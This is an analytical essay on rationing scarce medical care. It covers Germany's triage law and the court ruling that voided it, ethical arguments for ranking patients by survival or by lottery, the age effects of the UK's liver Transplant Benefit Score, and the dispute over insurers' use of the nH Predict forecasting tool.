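Parliament chose to set a triage criterion in section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022), allowed doctors to allocate scarce intensive care only by patients' "current and short-term" probability of survival. Another illness counted only if it considerably reduced the chance of surviving the present one. Doctors could not consider disability, age, frailty, quality of life or life expectancy beyond the short term. The law exempted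 beds and ventilators that doctors had already allocated, so patients in intensive care kept their place.

Two experienced intensive care specialists had to examine each patient independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third examined the patients and the majority decided. Only one of these doctors could be involved in the patients' direct care. If a patient had a disability or an additional illness, the doctors also had to consider the view of an expert in that condition, by video if necessary. The treating doctor had to record the reasons and how each participant had voted. The bill did not require a score, so the decision depended on the doctors' judgement, whereas the triage officer under the Pittsburgh policy did little more than calculate points.

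The ban on considering age rests on a factual mistake. The bill excluded criteria that do not affect short-term survival and gave age and frailty as examples. The enacted text, as Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung reprinted it, kept the general clause. But Hermsen and colleagues found in their American data that age does affect short-term survival. A German doctor who knew this could either ignore age and misjudge the odds, or use it and risk breaking the law. Lawmakers may have meant doctors to examine the effects of ageing directly instead of relying on age itself. That would be reasonable if the examination captured those effects, but in the American data age predicted death even after doctors had measured organ failure.

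Fourteen doctors and their union, the Marburger Bund, challenged the law, arguing that it restricted their freedom to practise medicine. In an order of 23 September 2025, published that November, the same court declared section 5c void. *Germany*, a Library of Congress report, explains that rules on how to choose among patients restrict this freedom, and that only a legislature with power over the subject may impose them. The federal government had relied on its power to legislate against communicable diseases. The judges found that section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic rather than with fighting it, which left the subject to the 16 states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

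The court therefore did not rule on the law's content, including whether a legislature may make short-term survival the only criterion or forbid doctors to move a ventilator from one patient to another. It also rejected the doctors' appeal to freedom of conscience, because they had described their work only in general terms, without citing particular treatment decisions. The 2021 ruling still requires German legislatures to protect disabled people, so they have to replace the law, which is legally treated as if it had never existed. Until they do, doctors again rely on professional recommendations, which the court found insufficient in 2021.

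The gap also matters for criminal law, as the law firm Heuking notes in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). Under German law, a doctor who can save only one of two new patients commits no offence by choosing either. Taking a ventilator from a patient who still needs it is legally riskier, because many legal scholars would treat it as homicide even if it saves someone else. Section 5c had clearly banned such withdrawals.

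In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the medical chamber in Bremen, which had opposed the ban on reallocating ventilators since 2022, welcomed the ruling. By contrast, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protection at once in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

The states have moved slowly. In December 2025 Berlin's government said, in answer to a parliamentary question by Wahlen (2025), *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, that all 16 states should have the same rules and that the states were still discussing how to proceed. In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed that a law was necessary. According to their minutes, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they decided to commission a legal opinion on what it must contain and whether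 the states can pass it themselves or need federal legislation. The Library of Congress report describes another possible route, a federal law regulating the contracts between doctors and patients.

### Three ways to use a survival forecast

A hospital that accepts the German criterion can still use forecasts in several ways. Suppose three people need the same ventilator and each will certainly die without it.

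| Patient | Survival with the ventilator | Expected further life if they survive | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renate, 74, healthy until she caught pneumonia | 70% | 12 years | 8.4 |
| Markus, 45, has a muscle disease that weakens his breathing | 60% | 5 years | 3.0 |
| Elif, 30, has severe sepsis | 50% | 45 years | 22.5 |

Ranking by short-term survival puts Renate first, Markus second and Elif last. Ranking by life-years multiplies each person's chance of survival by the years they would gain, which puts Elif first and Markus last. A hospital could instead use the forecast only to exclude patients who are almost certain to die. None of the three patients has a chance of survival close to the 3% used to define futility, so all would remain eligible and a lottery would decide.

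| Rule | Order | Survivors per 100 such cases | Years gained per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term survival | Renate, Markus, Elif | 70 | 840 |
| Life-years | Elif, Renate, Markus | 50 | 2,250 |
| Exclude near-certain death, then draw lots | Equal chances | 60 | 1,130 |

Ranking by life-years gains the most years of life but saves the fewest people. The court's objection to this rule applies to Markus, whose disease moves him from second place under short-term survival to last. But ranking by short-term survival gets him a ventilator only if there are two. If there is one, he has a chance of getting it only under the lottery.

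*Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) puts saving lives first and extra years of life second, partly because doctors in a crisis have little time and information. White and Lo's original Pittsburgh policy gave more weight to long-term outlook, but under the 2021 revision Markus's five years would not count against him.

The case for ranking patients by short-term survival depends on four claims: saving more lives is better, the patients with the best odds are the ones treatment will save, doctors can know each patient's odds, and choosing by those odds is fair when everyone has an equal claim to treatment.

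### Saving more lives

Emanuel and colleagues consider it a duty to get the most benefit from scarce treatment, and Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson defend the same aim in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*. The best-known opponent, the philosopher John Taurek, imagines in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance. He argues that each person stands to lose their own life and nobody suffers the combined loss of five deaths, so the larger number is not worse for anyone.

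Philosophers including Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have answered him with an argument about ties. If one person on each side needs saving, a coin toss is fair. If a second person then joins one side and the hospital still tosses a coin, that person's presence has made no difference, as if their life did not count. This is a good reason to save five people instead of one, and most people share the intuition.

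The ventilator case is different, though, because only one person can receive the ventilator, whichever rule the hospital follows, so choosing Renate saves no one else. The ten additional survivors in the table appear only when the hospital makes the same choice a hundred times, so the argument has to justify a policy rather than a single decision.

One way to justify the ranking is to consider what people would choose before falling ill. Someone who does not know which of the three patients they will be has a 23% chance of surviving under the ranking (a third of 70%) and 20% under the lottery, so they should prefer the ranking. But Markus has known about his disease for years, and he would have no chance under the ranking and a 20% chance under the lottery. The people who complained to the Constitutional Court in 2020 were in his position, because they could already see where a ranking would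 place them.

Defenders can reply that Markus would not always compete against patients with better odds, and that many disabilities have no effect on surviving pneumonia or sepsis. Someone who is deaf or paraplegic may gain from a ranking as often as anyone else. This reply answers the objection for disabled people as a group, but it does little for those whose condition affects their chance of survival.

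Germany's Federal Constitutional Court wrote in 2021 that human dignity, which the Basic Law protects, forbids weighing one life against another. It cited its 2006 judgment striking down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. But the court thought parliament could set criteria for allocating treatment. Shooting down a plane kills its passengers to save others, while a doctor who chooses one patient leaves another to die of illness. This distinction between killing and letting die explains why German law treats new patients differently from patients already on a ventilator, although it would not satisfy someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters.

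### Odds, benefit and time on the ventilator

Section 5c applied to treatment that patients needed to survive, so for most people who need a ventilator, the chance of surviving with it is a fair measure of benefit. The chance of surviving with an intensive care bed is a poorer measure of the bed's benefit.

The length of treatment also affects how many lives a ventilator can save. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of survival and needs a ventilator for 24 days, while two others, one arriving after the other, each have a 45% chance and need it for 12 days. Treating the first patient saves 0.6 lives on average, and treating the other two saves 0.9. A hospital that compares only the odds chooses the first patient, which saves fewer lives. Savulescu and colleagues therefore count the expected length of treatment. Section 5c did not, so even with perfect forecasts it would not have saved the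 most lives.

The ban on reallocating ventilators was a bigger departure from that aim. Under section 5c, a patient whose chance of survival had fallen to 10% kept the ventilator even if a newcomer with an 80% chance would die without it. Emanuel and colleagues think moving the ventilator in such a case is justified and want hospitals to warn patients of this on admission. In *A Costly Separation Between Withdrawing and Withholding Treatment in Intensive Care*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014) argue that stopping a treatment is no worse than never starting it, if the reasons are the same. They also warn that a ban discourages doctors from trying treatment on patients with uncertain prospects, since they cannot withdraw it later.

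The German Disability Council, an alliance of disability organisations, wants to keep the ban. In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2026), it says that doctors must not end a treatment that still makes medical sense because another patient seems more likely to survive in the short term. Without the ban, a patient with a disability would be compared with each newly admitted patient. Walsh and colleagues' simulation of New York's guideline gives the Council some support, although the net loss of lives in the simulation came from a rule that wrongly classed slow recoveries as failures. The case for the ban is therefore strongest when doctors cannot tell whether a patient is recovering slowly or dying.

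### Knowing the odds for one person

Ranking patients requires forecasts accurate enough to distinguish between those with similar prospects. The SOFA score could barely do this among ventilated COVID-19 patients. The German approach of asking two doctors avoids a score's fixed errors, but specialists often disagree about the same patient.

Evidence before the court suggests that doctors' errors are also biased against disabled patients. The German Medical Association told the judges that intensive care decisions can involve "subjective elements". Other experts reported that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives and unconsciously rely on stereotypes. Emergencies leave little time to correct a first impression. A second specialist is a weak safeguard if both doctors share the stereotype, so the requirement to hear someone with expertise in the disability may have been the most useful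 part of the procedure. However, it took time, and the court had warned parliament not to overburden hospitals.

The Disability Council wants hospitals to appoint trained representatives who speak for disabled patients during triage. It also wants the law to forbid scales that classify people by frailty, and to require an individual assessment free of generalisations. Doctors cannot fully meet that last demand, because a doctor who gives Markus a 60% chance of survival is relying on what happened to other people with weak breathing muscles, whether from a database or from memory. A hospital can choose a comparison group that reflects his lung function, not just his diagnosis or his wheelchair, which would remove most of the stereotyping that the Council fears.

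The court considered scales acceptable in principle because they can speed up urgent decisions and help doctors treat patients equally. But it saw a risk in using a scale on which needing help with everyday tasks counts as a sign of poor prospects.

Uncertainty about survival estimates weakens the case for ranking most when patients have similar estimated chances. If Renate's and Markus's true chances could each be ten percentage points higher or lower than estimated, doctors cannot be confident that Renate's are better. Emanuel and colleagues recommend a lottery for patients with similar prognoses, so they and the advocates of lotteries disagree mainly about how large a difference has to be before it counts. The German bill made survival probability the only permissible basis for a decision, but it did not specify how large a difference had to be and contained no rule for ties.

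### Equal claims

Even if the forecasts are accurate and the differences large, Renate, Markus and Elif have the same claim to treatment, since each needs it to live. John Broome argues in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, a lottery respects those claims by giving everyone an equal chance. Renate's better odds mean that treating her does more good, but on this view they do not strengthen her claim. Broome accepts that doing more good can sometimes outweigh fairness. Silva (2020) went further in *Ventilators by Lottery*, calling lotteries the least unjust way to allocate ventilators during the pandemic.

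The German Disability Council reaches a similar position on legal grounds. It accepts current and short-term survival as the only criterion, but it wants doctors to use it solely to establish whether each patient has a real prospect of surviving, without comparing the chances of those who do. The criterion in section 5c would then be a threshold instead of a ranking. The 2021 ruling does not clearly support this reading, since the judges called the prospect of survival a permissible criterion for allocating treatment and did not limit it to a minimum threshold. The Council's paper also proposes no method for choosing among patients who pass, so a hospital would need a lottery or would fall back on arrival order.

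Disability scholars add that some patients have worse odds of survival because they received worse care for years, so ranking by odds penalises them again. The same argument applies to poverty and underlies the revised Pittsburgh policy's deduction for disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Critics can answer that such adjustments help only people whom the hospital identifies as disadvantaged, and may lead to more deaths if a deduction moves someone ahead of a patient with much better prospects.

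A compromise is to hold a lottery in which each patient's chance of winning is proportional to their chance of survival. In the example, Renate would get a 39% chance of the ventilator, Markus 33% and Elif 28%. This would save about 61 people in 100 such cases, only one more than an equal lottery, because the weights are similar. It gives every patient a chance but loses most of the extra lives that a strict ranking would save.

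The choice depends on how many lives the ranking saves. With perfect forecasts, giving patients equal chances would lose ten more lives in a hundred cases, and I expect most people outside Markus's position would find that unacceptable. But in the Rochester simulation, real scores improved far less on a lottery, and with gains that small, fairness is a much stronger reason to prefer a lottery.

### American disability law

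Disability groups in the United States raised the same objections in complaints to the Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department. The first, in March 2020, concerned plans in Washington State and Alabama. Alabama's plan listed people with severe intellectual disabilities as possible poor candidates for a ventilator, and the state withdrew it after the office intervened. Pennsylvania removed a list of impairments that lowered patients' priority. Later that year, Tennessee and Utah agreed to drop criteria such as long-term life expectancy and the expected length of treatment. American regulators thus opposed ranking by life-years more than a year before the German court did.

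The office also wanted hospitals to adjust scores for existing disabilities. The SOFA score measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which includes a score for speech. A patient with cerebral palsy who has never spoken clearly can therefore get points for brain failure even when their brain function hasn't changed, much as the bus driver gets points for her old kidney disease.

Legal scholars disagreed about how far disability law limits triage. Bagenstos (2020), in *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, argued that protocols violate disability law if they lower a patient's priority because of an existing disability that does not stop the treatment from working. Persad (2020), in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, replied that the law allows hospitals to consider the chance of survival, the length of treatment and even life expectancy afterwards, as long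 as they rely on medical evidence rather than stereotypes. Under Persad's reading, a hospital could lawfully rank Markus last.

In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule on disability discrimination in medical treatment, under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. It covers hospitals that receive the department's funding, which is nearly all of them. They may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because they think the patient will be a burden on others, or because they consider a disabled person's life less valuable. Doctors may still refuse treatment that is not clinically appropriate for the individual. The rule also restricts methods that discount the value of extending life because of a disability.

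Ranking by life-years does not obviously break that last provision, since it gives each of Markus's five years the same weight as each of Elif's 45, and he ranks lower only because he has fewer of them. But it would tend to screen out people whose disabilities shorten their lives. A hospital would have to show that the criterion was necessary, and ranking by short-term survival is easier to defend.

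Texas and 16 other states sued over the regulation in September 2024, mainly because of its provisions on gender dysphoria and care outside institutions. At the end of 2025 the case was still pending and the section on medical treatment was in force. The health department had proposed changing only the passages on gender dysphoria.

A separate rule from May 2024, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, including paper flowcharts as well as artificial intelligence. Since May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce their risk of discrimination. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the duty on decision tools in place.

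This duty to search for risky tools works poorly for survival scores. SOFA does not use race, so the search would not flag it for race, despite its bias against Black patients. Adding age would bring SOFA within the search, even though age improved its predictions, including those for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still covers SOFA, but to detect the bias, someone first has to compare its predictions with the deaths in each group.

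## Liver allocation by predicted benefit in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom ranks most adults waiting for a liver by their Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. German and American triage rules instead ranked patients by their chance of surviving with treatment. NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's public body for organ donation, introduced this ranking in March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, know of no earlier scheme that offered organs by predicted benefit.

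Benefit is easier to estimate for liver transplants than for ventilators, because almost everyone who needs a ventilator gets one in ordinary times. People who need a new liver join a waiting list, which had 781 patients according to NHS Blood and Transplant's annual report for 2024/25. Some die before a liver arrives, and patients' records from the list give statisticians at least partial evidence of survival without a transplant.

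### Two survival curves

The score combines two survival models. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on the statistical methods, calls them M1 and M2. M1 estimates survival on the waiting list. Its first version used 4,827 adult registrations from 2006 to 2012, and it counts a patient as lost if they die waiting or become too ill to stay on the list. M2 estimates survival after a transplant with the particular liver on offer, and its first version used 3,484 transplants from the same years. The score is the difference between the two over five years:

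score = ∫₀⁵ S(t | transplant) dt − ∫₀⁵ S(t | waiting list) dt

Each integral is the area under a survival curve and equals the expected time alive within the five years. NHS Blood and Transplant counts this time in days. Someone certain to live for five years with the transplant and to die today without it would score about 1,826, the number of days in five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how the score is used to allocate livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. Patients in immediate danger, some children and people who need several organs come first. A computer then assigns each remaining liver at random to one of two lists, with a 90% chance of the main list, for patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of a list for "variant syndromes". These are conditions, such as unbearable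 itching, that severely reduce quality of life but are not reflected in the usual measures of urgency. Patients on the variant list are ranked by waiting time.

On the main list, the computer selects everyone with a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's. It then scores each patient using 16 facts about them, including age, diagnosis and blood test results, and six about the donor, including age and diabetes. A patient's score therefore changes from one liver to the next, and their rank can change too.

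### Why older patients rank higher

Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues criticised the score in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023). Members of the same group then tested how it affects patients of different ages and published the results in 2024. They studied 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002 and who were ill enough for the waiting list.

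| Median prediction within five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The older patients gain almost twice as much as the younger ones, with median scores of 1,317 and 706. These medians differ slightly from the table because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. The groups overlapped little, with three-quarters of the older patients scoring above 1,116 and three-quarters of the younger ones below 1,095.

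Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differs between the groups. Of the 624 days that separate their scores, 598 come from the waiting-list model. In this comparison the score therefore almost entirely measures urgency, and it rates older patients as far more urgent. Yet the two groups were equally ill by the usual measure, UKELD, a UK score calculated from blood tests, with a median of 56 in both. The American and European equivalents also showed no difference.

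Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could reach a benefit score at which an offer was likely. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to reach such a score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger people seem unable to get a liver through the scheme however ill they are. The Edinburgh results come from one unit and use modelled scores instead of actual offers, so they cannot show how many patients are in that position.

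### How the horizon changes the order

After a transplant, both age groups score close to the five-year maximum of 1,826 days, at 1,573 and 1,599. A 30-year-old who may live for decades with a new liver can therefore score barely higher than a 65-year-old who may live for ten years. Seven patient groups raised this in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint response to the official review of the scheme. They explain that the designers chose five years because longer follow-up was not available at the time, and they ask the scheme to give more weight to survival beyond that point.

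The Edinburgh figures stop at five years, so the rest of this example uses invented numbers to show how much a longer horizon would change. Suppose 80% of patients in both groups are alive five years after a transplant, and these survivors live another 10 years on average if they are older and another 30 if they are younger. Without a transplant, none of the older patients and 15% of the younger ones are alive after five years, and these younger survivors live another five years on average. Suppose also that deaths after the fifth year occur at an even pace.

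| Horizon | Years gained, older patient | Years gained, younger patient | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 | 1.9 | Older |
| 10 years | 7.2 | 5.2 | Older |
| 15 years | 9.7 | 8.5 | Older |
| 20 years | 11.2 | 11.7 | Younger |
| Whole lifetime | 11.7 | 25.2 | Younger |

All five rows describe the same two patients with the same prospects. The obvious reform, doubling the horizon to ten years, narrows the gap but leaves the older patient in front. The younger patient comes out ahead only when the horizon is almost two decades, and a model with a horizon that long would have to be trained on transplants that predate today's surgery and drugs.

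The shift appears smaller in real data. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, over a period longer than five years. The survival gain was 6.4 years at ages 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 and over. Adults aged 18 to 29 gained 4.9 years, less than the middle-aged, because they lived longest without a transplant. Doctors choose who receives a transplant, so part of each gain may reflect that selection. Even so, these results suggest that the two-to-one advantage of older patients in Edinburgh depends heavily on the five-year cut-off.

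A lifetime horizon would also be unfair, because it would rank patients by life-years. Germany's constitutional court rejected that approach for triage because it disadvantages people whose disability shortens their lives. Under the five-year cap, someone certain to live for eight years after a transplant gets the same credit as someone certain to live for forty. The cap therefore protects patients with other serious illnesses but disadvantages young patients, and better data cannot settle which matters more.

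The score also counts every day alive equally, regardless of the patient's quality of life. A young patient whose liver fails slowly may survive for years on the waiting list, and the model subtracts all of that time from their predicted benefit. The seven patient groups quote a patient who waited more than three years, had to give up work, could do little but nap on the sofa, and received a transplant at 39. Another, who received a liver at 27, had secretly planned suicide. The prediction that these patients would survive a long time without a transplant is accurate, but they would gladly have exchanged that time for an earlier transplant.

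### What the waiting list does not show

Most of the age gap comes from the waiting-list model, so its weaknesses matter most. The main difficulty is that patients leave the list when they get a liver. Between 2006 and 2016 hospitals generally gave livers to those in greatest need, so the patients who left the waiting-list data this way were often the ones closest to death.

Suppose 20 people are waiting for a liver, ten of them very ill and ten mildly ill, and eight of the very ill get transplants on the first day. Within the year, one of the two remaining very ill patients dies, and so does one of the ten mildly ill. The recorded death rate without a transplant is then two in 12, or 17%. If nobody had received a liver, about five of the very ill and one of the mildly ill would have died, or 30% of the 20.

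The statisticians who built the first version dealt with this by estimating each patient's chance of leaving the list through a transplant and giving extra weight to those who stayed despite a high chance of leaving. In the example, each remaining very ill patient counts for five, which restores the 30%. But the weights can correct only for what the registry records. If surgeons also picked out patients who looked frail or were deteriorating fast, the ones left behind were healthier than their blood tests suggest, and the model will overestimate how long such patients can wait, which lowers their scores. This could explain some of the long survival that the model predicts for younger patients, although nobody has measured how much. The weights also made the estimates much less certain, and NHS Blood and Transplant did not use them when it chose the factors for an updated model in 2021.

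The second problem is that hardly any data exist for the last three of the five years the model has to predict, because the great majority of patients have received a liver, died or left the list for another reason within two years of joining it. For the update, the statisticians therefore stopped relying on the registry for the basic shape of the survival curve. For patients without cancer, they took published short-term death rates for a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease of typical severity and applied them day by day for five years. This method assumes that the short-term risk continues unchanged, which may be roughly right for some types of patient but wrong for others.

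### Liver cancer

Patients with liver cancer often have livers that still work well, so their blood tests do not look urgent, but the tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer possible. NHS Blood and Transplant fits separate models for people with and without cancer, then ranks everyone on one list. If a model overestimates how long one group would survive on the waiting list, every member of that group moves down. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (the most common liver cancer) argues for a single model that estimates benefit for both groups on one scale.

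The committee that monitors the scheme noticed that few cancer patients were getting offers, and a working group began to look into it after November 2019. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a companion paper of results, describes 14 replays of the scheme's first full financial year using different versions of the score, covering 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donors. Some versions used more recent patients. Others changed the baseline year, which is the past year in which the model assumes each new patient joined the list. The model needs a baseline year because survival on the list varied over time. The original score used 2006 for new patients without cancer and 2009 for those with cancer.

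| Version of the score | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Deaths and removals from the list | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest baseline year | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest baseline year | 21% | 45 | 3,740 |
| Old data, latest group of years as baseline, no year for cancer | 24% | 52 | 3,659 |
| Version the working group recommended | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

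Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. They ranked first for between 3% and 24% of the livers in these examples, depending on the version of the model, while the number of deaths barely changed. A hospital that judged the models by deaths would have had little reason to prefer one to another, even though the choice determined whether most cancer patients had a realistic chance of being offered a liver.

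The working group chose between versions of the model by judging which were fair. It rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of livers, or for a larger share of livers than their share of the waiting list. This was reasonable, but the group was choosing the model by whether it gave the expected answer. The recommended version also produced about 200 fewer patient-years than the one in use. That loss is hard to interpret, because the statisticians calculated patient-years with one of the waiting-list models under test.

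Helping cancer patients, who are older on average than other patients, made the age problem worse. The recommended version would have given 45% of livers to people aged 60 or over, who made up 33% of the list and had actually received 38% of livers. The working group accepted this as a result of fairer access for cancer patients. New estimates took effect in October 2022, almost three years after the concerns led to a working group. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking whether the change had helped cancer patients as intended.

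### The record since 2018

Supporters of the score point to fewer deaths on the waiting list. Before 2018 each transplant centre received livers from its own region and generally chose the patient who seemed most in need, so a patient's chances depended partly on where they lived. In earlier simulations, ranking patients by benefit led to fewer deaths and more total years of life than ranking them by need or by survival after transplant. Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years deaths on the list fell significantly and survival measured from the day of listing rose, while survival after transplant did not worsen.

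The Edinburgh researchers accept that short-term deaths fell and add that death rates evened out across age groups. This is the best argument for letting age count. If older patients used to die on the list more often than younger ones, some of their extra urgency was real and the UKELD score did not capture it. Age improved the ventilator forecasts for the same reason.

Later data are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) follows adult patients up to September 2025 and compares each year with the years before the scheme.

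| Patients who died on the list or left it because they had become too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12%, depending on the year |
| Within two years of joining | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14%, depending on the year |

The scheme did clearly better than the old system in its best years but no better in its worst. The score may not be responsible for either result, because the pandemic interrupted named offers for more than three months in 2020 and closed several centres the following winter, and the supply of livers also varies. Among patients who joined the list in the year from March 2023, 61% received a transplant within a year, compared with 74% in the best year. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

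Running the score has also involved errors and manual corrections. When NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it also inadvertently introduced an untested change to the liver software. For eight days, this altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for each liver. After the 2022 update, being in hospital affected the scores of patients without cancer, because it was statistically significant in the new analysis. In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee and an advisory group, NHS Blood and Transplant set that factor to zero, which could immediately change a patient's place in the ranking.

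### What surgeons and appeals can correct

A liver offer goes to a named patient, and the surgeon, who has 45 minutes to accept or decline it, often declines. By September 2025, the typical patient with a named offer had received two such offers, and 69 patients had received 11 or more, including one who had received 34. Of about 4,400 livers offered to the main list outside the first wave of the pandemic, roughly 2,400 went to a patient named on the basis of the score.

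The surgeon's review of an offer can correct a score that is too high, because the surgeon can decline if the top-ranked patient has an infection or the liver is a poor match. It does little for a patient whose score is too low. The centre may accept a named offer only for the person named, so it cannot give the liver to another of its patients, such as a sicker 30-year-old. If the 30-year-old's score is never near the top, the centre never receives an offer for them.

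Centres can help such patients with livers that the score does not allocate. When several centres have declined a liver, it goes to a fast-track process in which centres choose the recipient. They also choose who receives livers from donors who died after their heart stopped, which accounted for about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood. Its *NLOS* (2025), a response to the official review, calls centres' freedom to choose recipients a lifeline for some of the charity's members. But these livers carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, so young patients whom the score passes over may have to accept a riskier organ to get one at all.

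The National Appeals Panel hears appeals for people who do not meet the criteria for joining the list. Each of the seven transplant centres has a vote, except the one that submitted the case, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Approved patients join the list but get no extra priority. Ten of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded later left the list because their health had deteriorated. There has been no comparable way to appeal against a low score.

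### The official review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme to decide whether to keep or change it. According to PSC Support, which responded to a draft in September 2025, the review attributed the long waits of some younger patients to the weight the score gives to age. It recommended a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and said that age should not be included without adjustment. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive extra points, and everyone would be able to calculate a score and appeal against their priority. PSC Support also reports that the draft criticised delays of more than five years in making changes that advisers had already agreed.

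Returning to allocation by need may change less than it seems to. In the Edinburgh data, predicted survival after a transplant accounted for only 26 of the 624 days' difference between the age groups, so dropping it would barely narrow the gap. The treatment of age in the waiting-list model matters far more. Removing age entirely would help patients in their thirties, but if older people die sooner at the same UKELD, more of them would die on the list. The designers of the new score will have to estimate that effect from better data, or decide how many such deaths they would accept for a fairer spread of transplants.

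Quality of life is even harder to include. PSC Support agrees with the review that there is no well-tested way to compare it between patients with different liver diseases. If questionnaire answers could raise a patient's priority, patients would also have a reason to overstate their symptoms.

The policy in force from October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were assessing the likely effects of the review's recommendations. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the doctors who criticised the score in *The Lancet* in 2023.

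## Insurers that end coverage at the predicted recovery date

American health insurers have used a program called nH Predict to forecast recovery and length of care for older patients in nursing facilities. The dispute over it is the best-documented case of an organisation being accused of using a clinical forecast as a limit on payment. nH Predict does not forecast survival, but an insurer could use predicted survival in the same way.

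The patients had Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public insurance for older people, and Medicare Advantage is a form of it that private companies run under government contract. After a serious illness or injury, many people in these plans go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. Medicare pays for the stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The insurer checks during the stay whether the patient still qualifies, and if it stops paying, the patient has to leave or pay.

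Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July, while he was relearning to balance after a month without exercise, and then told him that more days were not medically necessary. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

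### From a forecast to a notice

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this type of care for UnitedHealth's plans. Its program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, according to the complaint, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. The two sides disagree about what happens next.

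UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 1,500 of them review stays in progress. In nursing facilities, these reviewers use the program to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help choose the date for checking whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either extends coverage or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can refuse coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

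The plaintiffs allege that the forecast determined the decision and that no doctor seriously reviewed it. They say that naviHealth told its staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient. They would have had more if it applied to an average, because a coordinator could then offset a long stay with several short ones. The complaint does not specify which. Its source for the claim is the medical news site STAT. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

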